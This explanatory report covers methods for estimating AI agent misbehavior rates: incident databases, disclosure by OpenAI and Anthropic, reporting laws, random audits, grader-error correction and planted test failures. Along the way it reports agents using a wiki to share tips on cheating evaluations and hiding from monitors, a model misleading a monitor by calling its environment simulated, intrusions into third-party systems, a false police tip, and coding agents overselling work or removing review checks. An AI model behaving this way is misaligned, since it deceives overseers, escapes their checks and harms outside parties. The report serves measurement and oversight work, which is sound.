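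The entries also differ in how many incidents they cover. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry in the monitor that covers all of *Scheming in the wild*, with nearly 700 cases. The July figure has a separate entry. Together these two entries cover about a thousand incidents, while many others cover only one, so the number of entries per month mostly reflects news coverage.

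The people who maintain these databases generally acknowledge that incidents are missing. The OECD says the incidents in its monitor are probably only a subset of those that happen worldwide, and Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate how many events are missing from their registry. Calculating a rate would require both the share of incidents that reach the database and the amount of use that produced them, and none of these databases records either. They are more useful as lists of what can go wrong, which a company can compare with the kinds of incident its own monitor is designed to detect.

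### OpenAI and the German wiki

In spring 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents used it as a message board for roughly two months, exchanging tips on cheating in evaluations and hiding from human monitors.

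The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found more than 15,000 edits by agents. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators noticed the activity and started deleting pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses came to the site.

The public learned about this only in early September, from the researchers and Reuters. OpenAI then confirmed it but did not say when it had found out. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. If the visitors to the wiki were OpenAI staff, as the researchers believe, the company may have known for months, but the employees' accounts establish only that it knew for weeks.

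OpenAI said it did not disclose the episode because the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behavior the company had already reported, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. Both reasons are a problem for calculating a rate. The first limits the count to security incidents, a much narrower category than cases where an AI "acted against the developer's intentions". The second leaves out repeats, which a rate has to include, though it might be reasonable if the aim is only to tell people which behaviors exist.

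An incident missing from public counts may still be in a regulator's files. The European Commission confirmed it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. US Representatives Ryan and Casar had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer.

OpenAI has acknowledged several other incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened.

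An estimate of the chance that a company discloses an incident will probably be too low if it is based on how many of the incidents uncovered by outsiders the company had already announced. Journalists have little reason to uncover an incident that the company has already published, so their cases are mostly ones that it hasn't.

### OpenAI's new reporting rules

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out on 16 September 2026, together with six reports of misbehavior. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Under the new rules, any employee can flag a suspected case. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains that investigators then assess what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish it. They put each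 case on one of three tracks:

| Track | Cases it covers | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Cases that need little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Cases that need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, generally those involving third parties | No fixed date |

The incidents with outside victims, which are often the most serious, therefore have no deadline. The Hugging Face break-in would have been one of them, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI may issue an initial notice while it investigates, but security and legal obligations can delay the details (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, 2026). A count of published incidents for the latest few months may therefore be missing serious cases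 in particular.

OpenAI's own staff decide what to publish. The safety and alignment teams review each case, and employees they overrule can appeal to senior leaders. The company says it favors transparency when it is unsure how significant an incident is, but it doesn't promise to publish every unusual output. It wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. It would help analysts a great deal if OpenAI published the number of cases employees flag alongside the number it discloses. Outsiders could then fill in the disclosure row of a loss table, although incidents that no employee noticed would still be missing.

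The six reports can't be treated as six incidents, because one covers 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had inserted instructions to itself, including directions to ignore the developer's messages. The oldest case dates from October 2025, eleven months before publication. Some of the behavior occurred in training, so it doesn't belong in a field rate for customers' use. OpenAI warns that the reports don't show how often misalignment occurs and are not a comprehensive account of known cases.

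If the company in the invented example published only six of its 42 confirmed incidents, an outsider would calculate a misleadingly low naive field rate of 0.06 per 10,000 sessions, a fiftieth of the laboratory rate. The rate based on all 42 is 0.42. The whole difference between the two field rates would come from the company's decisions about what to publish, since it has already confirmed the other 36 incidents.

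### What the law requires companies to report

Laws could take some of these decisions away from companies, but the main laws apply only to severe events. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, cover the most powerful models.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does the company have to look for incidents? |
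|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" | It must keep track of serious incidents, but the article sets no standard for the search |
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Large developers must publish and follow a plan for identifying incidents, but the law sets no minimum amount of monitoring |
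| New York RAISE Act | Broadly similar to California | 72 hours | Broadly similar to California |

The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act sets deadlines of 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. Nolan attributes these deadlines to Article 55, which does not contain them.

An agent that deletes a customer's database table against instructions would rarely meet any of these triggers. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws would not cover events like the wiki takeover either. California's clause on deception probably comes closest, because the agents exchanged advice on hiding from monitors. But the behavior would also have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is hard to establish for cheating on evaluations.

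California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the company discovers the incident, so a company doesn't have to report incidents it never discovers. None of the three laws specifies how much traffic a company must examine. A developer with poor monitoring could therefore file fewer reports than a careful competitor whose models behave better, and a ranking based on those reports would wrongly place it above that competitor.

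### Why multipliers from other fields don't transfer

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method with the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected reactions to medicines. Researchers have measured how much such schemes miss by comparing them with a more complete source, and have done the same for harm in hospitals and car crashes.

Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In these studies, researchers searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting systems. The median estimate was that 94% went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

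*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report by the Inspector General of the US health department, found that hospitals' own reporting systems had captured about 14% of the harmful events it examined. Doctors identified these events by reviewing the records of a random sample of Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008, and investigators then asked the hospitals which ones were in their systems.

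In its study of 2019 crashes, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that police reports missed about 60% of crashes that only damaged property and 32% of crashes with nonfatal injuries. It based these estimates partly on a telephone survey that asked households about crashes they had not reported to the police.

An analyst who needs a detection probability might be tempted to borrow one of these. This is what they would do to the field count of 42 in the invented example:

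| Borrowed from | Share reported | Estimated total incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Drug reactions | 6% | 700 |
| Hospital harm | 14% | 300 |
| Crashes with property damage only | 40% | 105 |
| Crashes with nonfatal injuries | 68% | 62 |

The hospital figure gives exactly 300 incidents, the number predicted from the laboratory rate, but the match is a coincidence. The other figures are just as relevant to AI agents, and they give totals from 62 to 700.

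It isn't clear which count to multiply, because the borrowed figures describe reports by people, while a monitor detected most of the 42 incidents. Applying the same shares to only the 14 user reports gives totals between 21 and 233. The lowest total is impossible, because the company has already confirmed 42 incidents.

The reasons incidents go unreported differ too. Drivers know when they have crashed, so a telephone survey can find crashes that the police never heard about, but a survey of AI users would still miss every incident the users hadn't noticed. In the hospitals, staff had not regarded about 62% of the harmful events as reportable, so much of the gap came from how they understood the rules. A company with a clearer or vaguer definition of an incident would have a different gap.

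No single figure for underreporting works for every kind of event, even within one field. Police hear about a larger share of crashes with injuries than of minor ones, but Hazell and Shakir found that this pattern is unreliable for drug reactions. In some studies of general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for serious ones, but in several hospital studies it was still 95% for serious ones. An analyst therefore can't assume that the worst AI incidents will almost always become known.

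The Inspector General's method is more useful to an AI company than the 14% figure it produced. Doctors examined the records of randomly chosen patients whether or not anyone had reported a problem, so they could find harm that patients and staff had missed. A company can examine its agents' sessions in the same way.

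## Auditing a random sample of what was not flagged

The company in the invented example can use the Inspector General's method. Its monitor left almost all of the million sessions unflagged, and nobody knows how many incidents those sessions contain. Reviewers can't read them all, but they can read a random sample closely and scale up the number of incidents they find to estimate the total among the unflagged sessions.

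### How three incidents become an estimate of 186

The audit starts with a *sampling frame*, the list of sessions that could be drawn. Here it is every session in the period that the monitor did not flag. Staff should check the list against billing records, because the audit can't detect anything in a session that isn't on it. In this example, the list is complete, and the monitor flagged so few sessions that nearly a million remain.

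A random number generator then picks 20,000 of the unflagged sessions. Staff should fix that number in advance, since stopping as soon as they find an incident would tend to make the estimate too high. They should also keep every session selected. If a log is too incomplete to judge, they should record that rather than replace the session, because sessions with broken logs may be the ones that went wrong.

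The auditors have to look more closely than the monitor did, because if they only run the same model over the same records, they will repeat most of its mistakes. They could, for instance, compare the agent's closing message with the files it changed, or ask the customer what happened. It also helps to mix in a few flagged sessions so that the auditors don't expect every session to be clean.

Suppose they find 3 incidents. Each session in the sample represents 50 sessions, so the monitor failed to flag an estimated 150 incidents. The monitor and its reviewers confirmed another 36, which is about 19% of the estimated total of 186.

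The company should add 36 to the estimate of 150, not the full field count of 42. Five of the six incidents that only users reported happened in unflagged sessions, so the estimate already covers them. The sixth was flagged, but a reviewer dismissed the flag. Dismissed flags are outside the sampling frame, so the total of 186 leaves out any incidents lost that way. The company needs a separate sample of dismissed flags to estimate how many such incidents there are.

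Three is a small number to build on. An exact Poisson interval shows how uncertain it is. The lower limit is the average number of incidents per sample at which finding three or more would have only a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the average at which finding three or fewer would have only a 2.5% chance. Those averages are 0.62 and 8.77, and the other intervals follow from them:

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
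|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the audit sample | 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 |
| Incidents in all unflagged sessions | 150 | 31 to 438 |
| Total, with the 36 confirmed | 186 | 67 to 474 |
| Rate per 10,000 sessions | 1.86 | 0.67 to 4.74 |
| Share that the monitor and reviewers caught | 19% | 8% to 54% |

Even this wide interval partly resolves the disagreement between the company's managers and its safety team. If the field count of 42 were complete, the unflagged sessions would contain only five incidents, and the chance of finding three or more of them in a 2% sample would be about 1 in 13,000. The managers can't reasonably keep believing the naive rate. But the audit doesn't show that the safety team was right, because the interval includes 100 incidents as well as the 300 the team expected.

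### When an audit finds nothing

If incidents occur in a fraction r of unflagged sessions, the chance that n random sessions contain none is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. An audit that finds nothing in n sessions therefore gives a 95% upper limit of 3/n on the rate, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. (The limit is one-sided. A two-sided interval like the one in the table would use 3.7 instead of 3.)

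If the auditors had found nothing in their 20,000 sessions, the upper limit would be 1.5 per 10,000, or 150 incidents in a million sessions. This equals the best estimate from an audit that found three. A smaller audit would rule out less. After reading 500 sessions and finding nothing, a company could honestly report that it had found no incidents, while as many as 6,000 remained in the million.

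The rule also gives the size of audit a company needs:

| Rate in unflagged sessions | Sample in which finding nothing would rule out this rate | Sample that would contain about 10 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

Finding ten incidents is enough for a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about half the estimated rate to nearly twice it. The table assumes the company has many more sessions than it samples. A company with a million sessions could not use the last row.

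Human auditors can check for common misbehavior in little time, but the work quickly becomes impractical for rarer misbehavior. If an auditor needs five minutes per session, 300 sessions take 25 hours, and the 20,000 in the example take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 15 people a full year, so a company that wants to do this will probably have to use AI models for most of the reading or choose its sample more cleverly.

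### Sampling more heavily where the monitor's score is higher

Most monitors give each session a score, and the company flags sessions that score above a threshold. Sessions just below the threshold are more likely to contain incidents than sessions with very low scores, so it makes sense to sample them more heavily. To keep the estimate unbiased, the analyst uses *inverse-probability weighting*, which weights each incident by one divided by the probability that its session was sampled.

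Suppose 140 of the 150 missed incidents are among the 50,000 unflagged sessions with the highest scores, and the auditors read 10,000 sessions from each group:

| | Sessions | Missed incidents | Chance of being drawn | Expected finds | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores | 50,000 | 140 | 1 in 5 | 28 | 5 |
| Lower scores | 950,000 | 10 | 1 in 95 | 0.1 | 95 |

For the same effort as before, the auditors now find about 28 incidents instead of 3. The average estimate is still 150, because 28 × 5 is 140 and the low-scoring group contributes 10. The standard deviation of the estimate falls from about 86 to about 39, and a simple random audit would need about 91,000 sessions to match that. But an analyst who forgot the weights and multiplied the 28 finds by 50 would report about 1,400 missed incidents instead of 150.

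The scores may be wrong about which sessions are likely to contain missed incidents. Suppose the split is reversed, with 10 missed incidents in the higher group and 140 in the lower one. The weighted estimate is still right on average, but its standard deviation rises to about 115, which is worse than for a simple random audit. The auditors also have a 23% chance of finding nothing in the lower group. They would then estimate about 10 missed incidents instead of 150, with no obvious sign of a mistake.

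A monitor can give a serious case a low score because of the same thing that makes the case serious. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes running the company's offline monitor on the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to PyPI. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's written claim that the environment was a simulation. An audit guided by that monitor's scores would have put the company's most worrying incident in the group it sampled least.

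The low-scoring group therefore needs a substantial share of the sample, and no weighting could correct for leaving it out entirely. The company can also decide where to sample more by using features that don't depend on the monitor's score, such as whether the agent had access to customer data.

Anthropic used a similar weighting to estimate how often its models in training justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that a website or application was simulated. It graded samples from families of tasks and weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family. For certain computer-use tasks, the estimate for Mythos 5 fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. These aren't field rates, and the websites really were simulated, but the method would work just as well on customers' sessions.

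### Correcting for the auditors' mistakes

The estimate of 150 assumes that the auditors recognise every incident in their sample and never mistake a clean session for one. *Sensitivity* is the share of real incidents that they recognise, and *specificity* is the share of clean sessions that they pass as clean. If the auditors miss one incident in four, their sensitivity is 0.75, the three incidents they found represent four in the sample, and the estimate rises from 150 to 200.

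False alarms can matter even more. Even with a specificity of 0.9999, the auditors would wrongly report one clean session in 10,000. In 20,000 sessions they would produce two false alarms on average, so two of the three finds could be mistakes.

The standard way to correct for both errors is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a short derivation. Let θ be the true share of sessions with an incident and a the share that the auditors report. What they report is a mixture of real incidents that they recognised and clean sessions that they got wrong:

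a = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (a + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, a is 3 in 20,000, or 0.00015. The estimated number of missed incidents depends heavily on the assumed error rates:

| Assumption about the auditors | Estimated missed incidents |
|---|---|
| No mistakes | 150 |
| They miss one incident in four | 200 |
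| They wrongly report 1 clean session in 10,000 | 50 |
| Both | 67 |

At a false-alarm rate of 2 in 10,000, the formula gives a negative number, which analysts usually replace with zero. A negative result means only that false alarms alone could explain the apparent incidents in the sample, so the zero isn't evidence that the monitor caught every incident.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction when an AI model does the grading. The correction works well when the behavior is common, but a grader accurate enough for common behavior can be useless for rare behavior. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar comments. On pairs of comments with known answers, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar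 ones. That specificity of 96.8% was adequate for comparing comments, but an auditor with the same specificity would raise about 640 false alarms in 20,000 clean sessions, enough to hide three real incidents.

Low sensitivity also makes the corrected estimate uncertain. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that checked customer-facing agents in production and had a sensitivity of only about 0.2. If such a judge reports a defect in one case in ten, the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's exact error rates. The paper treats this as an order-of-magnitude illustration, partly because the 0.2 is the share of defect patterns the judge found, not the share of individual defects. In one dataset the judge flagged nothing, so the correction had no signal to scale up. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that when a judge's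 sensitivity is close to its false-alarm rate, the denominator of the correction formula is close to zero, so small errors in the inputs can change the estimate enormously.

The auditors' error rates are also estimates. Suppose the company tests its auditors on 20 known incidents and they recognise 15. Their estimated sensitivity is 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.91, so finding three incidents in the audit could mean that anywhere from 164 to 295 were missed, even before allowing for chance in the audit sample. If they recognised all 20, their sensitivity could still be as low as 0.86. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty by drawing 200,000 plausible combinations of the reported rate, sensitivity and specificity, and calculating the corrected result for each. The method allows for imperfect sensitivity even when auditors get a perfect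 score on a small test.

Specificity is harder to establish for rare incidents. By the rule of three, auditors would have to judge about 30,000 clean sessions without a false alarm to show that their false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000. Someone would first have to establish that all 30,000 sessions were clean, which is what the audit itself is meant to determine.

Having a second person check the sessions the first auditor reported is much easier. In the example there are only three, so the company can spend a day on each. If the second reviewer works independently and upholds one false alarm in 20, the expected number of false alarms falls from 2 to 0.1. The reviewer shouldn't know which sessions were reported, so the company should mix the three with some clean ones. The second check can't recover incidents that the first auditor missed, and it will sometimes reject real ones, so the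 formula should use the combined sensitivity of both steps.

### Anthropic's two searches

In 2026, Anthropic searched far more records than any of these audits would, but it did not choose them at random. It first reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs. It had selected runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the Internet, and within a day it had found the three incidents it later disclosed.

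Anthropic had so many transcripts, and wanted to disclose so quickly, that it relied on an AI agent to look through them, which it called an "agentic search". The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had Internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

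Anthropic missed the fourth incident because it was outside the sampling frame, and examining the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have found it. The incident had gone undetected for about seven months, compared with about three for the earliest one known until then. It brought the total to four incidents in seven runs, but an analyst shouldn't divide four by 141,006, because the fourth came from outside those runs.

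Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as transcripts from training environments, agents started by other agents, and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of Internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

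A random audit would have given every transcript a known chance of close examination. In this search, about 472 million transcripts, or 98% of the total, had no chance of it because the initial scan did not flag them. The negative result is reassuring if several assumptions hold.

One assumption is that the 481 million transcripts included the ones that mattered, which the earlier search had missed. The 481 million covered Anthropic's own testing and training, so the result can't be applied to customers' use. Another assumption is that incidents leave the signs the scan looked for. This is plausible for attacks on outside systems, but an agent that deletes files on an internal server, or lies about its work, may leave no public address in the transcript.

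The result also depends on Claude recognising the incidents it read. It found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but four is a small test. If Claude recognised only half of such incidents, it would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also designed the search after studying these incidents, so the search was probably better at finding them than unfamiliar ones. And a reviewing model could be misled by another model's account of its actions, as the offline monitor was.

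Finally, the result covers only incidents about as severe as the four, or worse. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four other kinds of misbehavior. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its tools. Anthropic considers these significantly less severe than the earlier incidents, so they don't contradict its September statement. But many of them would count as incidents under a definition based on what the developer or user intended, so an analyst using that definition would have been wrong to record zero other incidents in September.

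In one of these cases, it is hard to tell where the search failed. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the police say that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, nearly three weeks after it published the results of the large search. If the transcript was among the 481 million, the initial scan should have selected it because the task involved websites, but Claude might then have missed it or rated it too minor. If the transcript wasn't among them, the search again covered an incomplete set of transcripts.

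A filtered search was still the right choice for Anthropic's purpose. If it had instead drawn 30,000 of the 472 million unselected transcripts at random and found nothing, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1 in 10,000, or about 47,000 transcripts. To rule out more than ten severe incidents, it would have needed to examine about 140 million. Filtering is therefore much better for finding a few extreme cases. Anthropic could also use random sampling, which is better for estimating how often ordinary cases happen. Even a modest random sample of the transcripts the scan did not flag would test whether it was missing something common.

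Other searches from the same period have similar limits. In an update of 31 August, METR (2026) reported that an "initial scan" of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised more detail later. Without the number of runs and the method, nobody can use that result to set an upper limit on the rate of such incidents. On the same day, Anthropic reported that automated monitors had found no escapes in recent internal evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling, which isolates a model from other systems. That search excluded evaluations run in other ways, and all four of Anthropic's known intrusions happened in evaluations built by an outside partner.

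### How often coding agents misbehaved in public sessions

A company measuring common misbehavior can avoid most of these difficulties by having an AI model grade every session. The AI research organisation Transluce did this for about 8,600 sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). More than half came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of real sessions between coding agents and open-source developers, and the rest came from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

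The team measured two behaviors. *Overselling* means the agent gives the user a materially better impression of its work than the evidence supports, for instance by claiming that tests passed when it never ran them. *Monitor evasion* means the agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission. In one example, an agent removed the review requirement that stopped it from merging its own code, merged the code, and restored the requirement.

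A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. Severe cases were a small part of the total:

| Sessions | Behavior | Sessions graded | Any instance | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | Monitor evasion | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Transluce's own | Overselling | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

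Claude Opus 5 graded each session using detailed written rules. It had to look for evidence in the agent's commands, tool results and reasoning, treat a case as not severe when the evidence was unclear, and exclude honest mistakes. The team developed the rules by running them on 100 random sessions, checking cases that the model had marked as severe, and comparing its verdicts with human labels on a small set. After several rounds of changes, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed every case marked as severe. It wrote the strongest argument that the behavior was absent, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. The team reviewed disagreements between the two models and revised the rules again.

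This second round of confirmation, done on a large scale, makes the figures for severe cases more credible. It was necessary at such low rates, because a judge that wrongly marked 1% of sessions as severe would have produced about half of the apparent cases. But the checks were aimed mainly at false alarms. Transluce describes no comparable search for severe cases among the sessions that Opus 5 did not flag, and gives no sensitivity or specificity for correcting the results. It also reports that lies by omission were difficult to catch and that the transcripts often lacked the information needed to judge severity. For the sessions in the dataset, 1.9% and 1.8% are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. A random audit of the unflagged sessions would help estimate by how much.

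The rates depend strongly on whose sessions they are. One developer accounted for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that person had given the agent many explicit rules about code review. A rate of 1.9% implies about 95 cases in all, although Transluce's breakdown by user adds up to only 76. Without that developer's cases, the rate would be nearer 1%. The usual 95% interval for 95 cases in 4,990 sessions is about 1.5% to 2.3%, but it assumes that sessions are independent, which these clearly aren't. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used a better method for a similar problem, recalculating its results 10,000 times and each time redrawing whole papers at random instead of individual pairs of comments. Redrawing whole users in the same way here would give a wider interval.

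The difference between 1.9% in SWE-chat and almost nothing in Transluce's own sessions is too large to be due to chance. Transluce's staff may give agents different tasks or supervise them differently, and many coding sessions contain no check that an agent could evade. To estimate how often agents evade checks when they have the opportunity, an analyst should count only sessions with such a check, which would give a higher rate. SWE-chat draws on public repositories, so it leaves out confidential work inside companies. An analyst shouldn't apply the 1.9% to all coding agents, but a company could apply the same grading rules to a random sample of its own sessions.

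## Planting known failures to measure detection

Auditors have to examine thousands of sessions to find a few incidents. A company can test its monitor with less work by planting misbehavior among its real sessions and checking how much of it the monitor and reviewers catch, because it already knows where the planted cases are.

In 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting known faults in a computer program to estimate how many of its original faults remained. As *Software Quality* explains, one member of a test team adds the known faults, and the others look for faults. If they find 70 of 100 planted faults, they have probably found about 70% of the original ones too. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records how often the screeners notice them.

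For AI systems, a *seeded failure* is a known example of misbehavior that someone plants in the monitored stream to see whether the monitor and reviewers catch it. The calculation has two steps:

detection probability = seeded failures caught / seeded failures planted

estimated total = real incidents caught / detection probability

Suppose the company in the invented example plants 200 transcripts of misbehavior among its logged sessions. The monitor flags and the reviewers confirm 120 of them, so the detection probability is 0.6. The reviewers also confirm 36 real incidents, so the estimated total is 36 / 0.6 = 60. As in the audit, the calculation uses 36 rather than the full field count of 42, because users had no chance to report the planted failures.

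### Why the seeding estimate disagrees with the audit

The exact 95% interval for 120 out of 200 is 53% to 67%, which puts the estimated total between 54 and 68. The number of real incidents that the monitor and reviewers caught is also subject to chance, and allowing for that widens the range to roughly 46 to 75. This looks far more precise than the audit's estimate of 186, which had an interval from 67 to 474.

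But the two estimates are hard to reconcile. If there were only 60 incidents, the monitor and reviewers missed 24, and a 2% audit sample would contain three or more of those only about 1% of the time. More likely, the planted failures were easier to catch than the real ones.

The interval doesn't cover that error. It shows how well 200 seeds measure the detection of seeds, and the company wants to know about real incidents. Planting 20,000 seeds instead of 200 would narrow the first interval from 54–68 to about 59–61, and the estimate would still be a third of the audit's. On average, the error depends on a ratio:

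estimated total = true total × (share of real incidents caught / share of seeds caught)

If the audit's best estimate is right, the monitor and reviewers caught 19% of real incidents and 60% of seeds, so seeding understates the total by a factor of about three. A company that believes its seeds are easier to catch than real incidents can still treat 60 incidents as a rough lower bound on the total, which is an improvement on 42.

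### Designing the test

What a seed measures depends on where the company plants it:

| What the company plants | Steps it tests |
|---|---|
| A finished case in the reviewers' queue | Recognition |
| A finished transcript among the logs | Flagging, any later filters, and recognition |
| A staged session, run by a real agent in a test account | Logging and every later step |

Staged sessions take the most work, because an agent has to misbehave somewhere it can't do damage. The company in the example planted finished transcripts, so its test would miss a platform that had stopped logging, whereas a few staged sessions on each platform would catch it.

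The reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted, because people look harder when they know a test is under way. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) describes planting software faults without telling the testers. The monitor is also an AI model and may notice that a transcript is artificial. Williams and colleagues found that a model could recognise nearly all transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests. The company can check for this by asking a person or another model to sort planted cases from ordinary sessions. If they do much better than chance, something other than the misbehavior distinguishes the planted cases.

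The company should also spread the planted cases over time. Anthropic's pipeline, for example, brings a researcher around 30 transcript summaries a week. Dozens of planted cases in one week could crowd out the real ones, and a reviewer who finds something wrong in every second transcript may start reading more carefully than usual.

It matters how many seeds are in each class of severity and difficulty, because a single average can be misleading. Suppose 120 of the 200 seeds were blatant and 80 subtle, and that reviewers sort the 36 real incidents in the same way:

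| | Seeds planted | Seeds caught | Share caught | Real incidents caught | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 120 | 108 | 0.90 | 27 | 30 |
| Subtle | 80 | 12 | 0.15 | 9 | 60 |

Estimating each class separately gives 90 incidents instead of 60, from the same seeds and 36 confirmed cases. Most of the uncertainty comes from the subtle class. Reviewers caught 12 of the 80 subtle seeds, which gives a 95% interval of 8% to 25% for the detection rate, so the nine subtle incidents found could represent between about 36 and 110.

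The company therefore needs more seeds in the classes where it catches the smallest share. To estimate the total to within about 30%, it needs roughly 30 seeds in a class where it catches 60%, 240 where it catches 15%, and 380 where it catches 10%. Severe incidents need their own class even if they are rare, because they aren't necessarily easy to catch.

Planted cases have to stay out of the incident records. If the company in the example forgot to remove the 120 planted cases it caught, its field count would rise from 42 to 162. Somebody outside the review team should keep a register of planted cases and tell reviewers that a case was planted as soon as they have given their verdict, before anyone contacts a customer or shuts down an agent. Airport software also notifies screeners straight after their decision that the weapon was fictitious.

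If the 80 seeds that the monitor missed stay in the logs, a random audit of 20,000 sessions would include 1.6 of them on average, enough to distort an audit that found only three incidents. The company can use the register to exclude these seeds from the count and to check whether the auditors recognised them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines how developers test the monitors they use on their own staff's agents. Anthropic and OpenAI both use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to show the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take. As far as GovAI knows, no other company has published anything about its offline monitoring.

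GovAI also doubts that OpenAI's result, that its monitor flagged everything employees had escalated, tells outsiders much. Anthropic publishes much more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, gives the share of several test sets that its monitor flagged, and in April Anthropic published further results in an assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview:

| Date | Test material | Share flagged |
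|---|---|---|
| February | 187 synthetic transcripts of subtle attacks | 91% |
| February | Two sets of example attacks from outside researchers (37 and 46 transcripts) | 100% and 98% |
| February | 5 real transcripts, edited by hand to include an attack | 5 of 5 |
| April | Synthetic single outputs, with the monitor that reads only output | 72% |
| April | Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behavior | 92%, later 100% |
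| April | 5 transcripts that staff wrote for an internal exercise | 4 of 5, later 5 of 5 |
| April | 7 real transcripts of reckless or risky behavior | 6 of 7, later 5 of 7 |

The later figures come from a version of the monitor that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. The 72% depends partly on what counts as an incident. Anthropic says some of the misses were cases where the model considered a misaligned action in its reasoning and then rejected it. The company would like to catch those cases, but they aren't incidents if the model did nothing wrong. A seed should meet the same definition as the incidents it represents.

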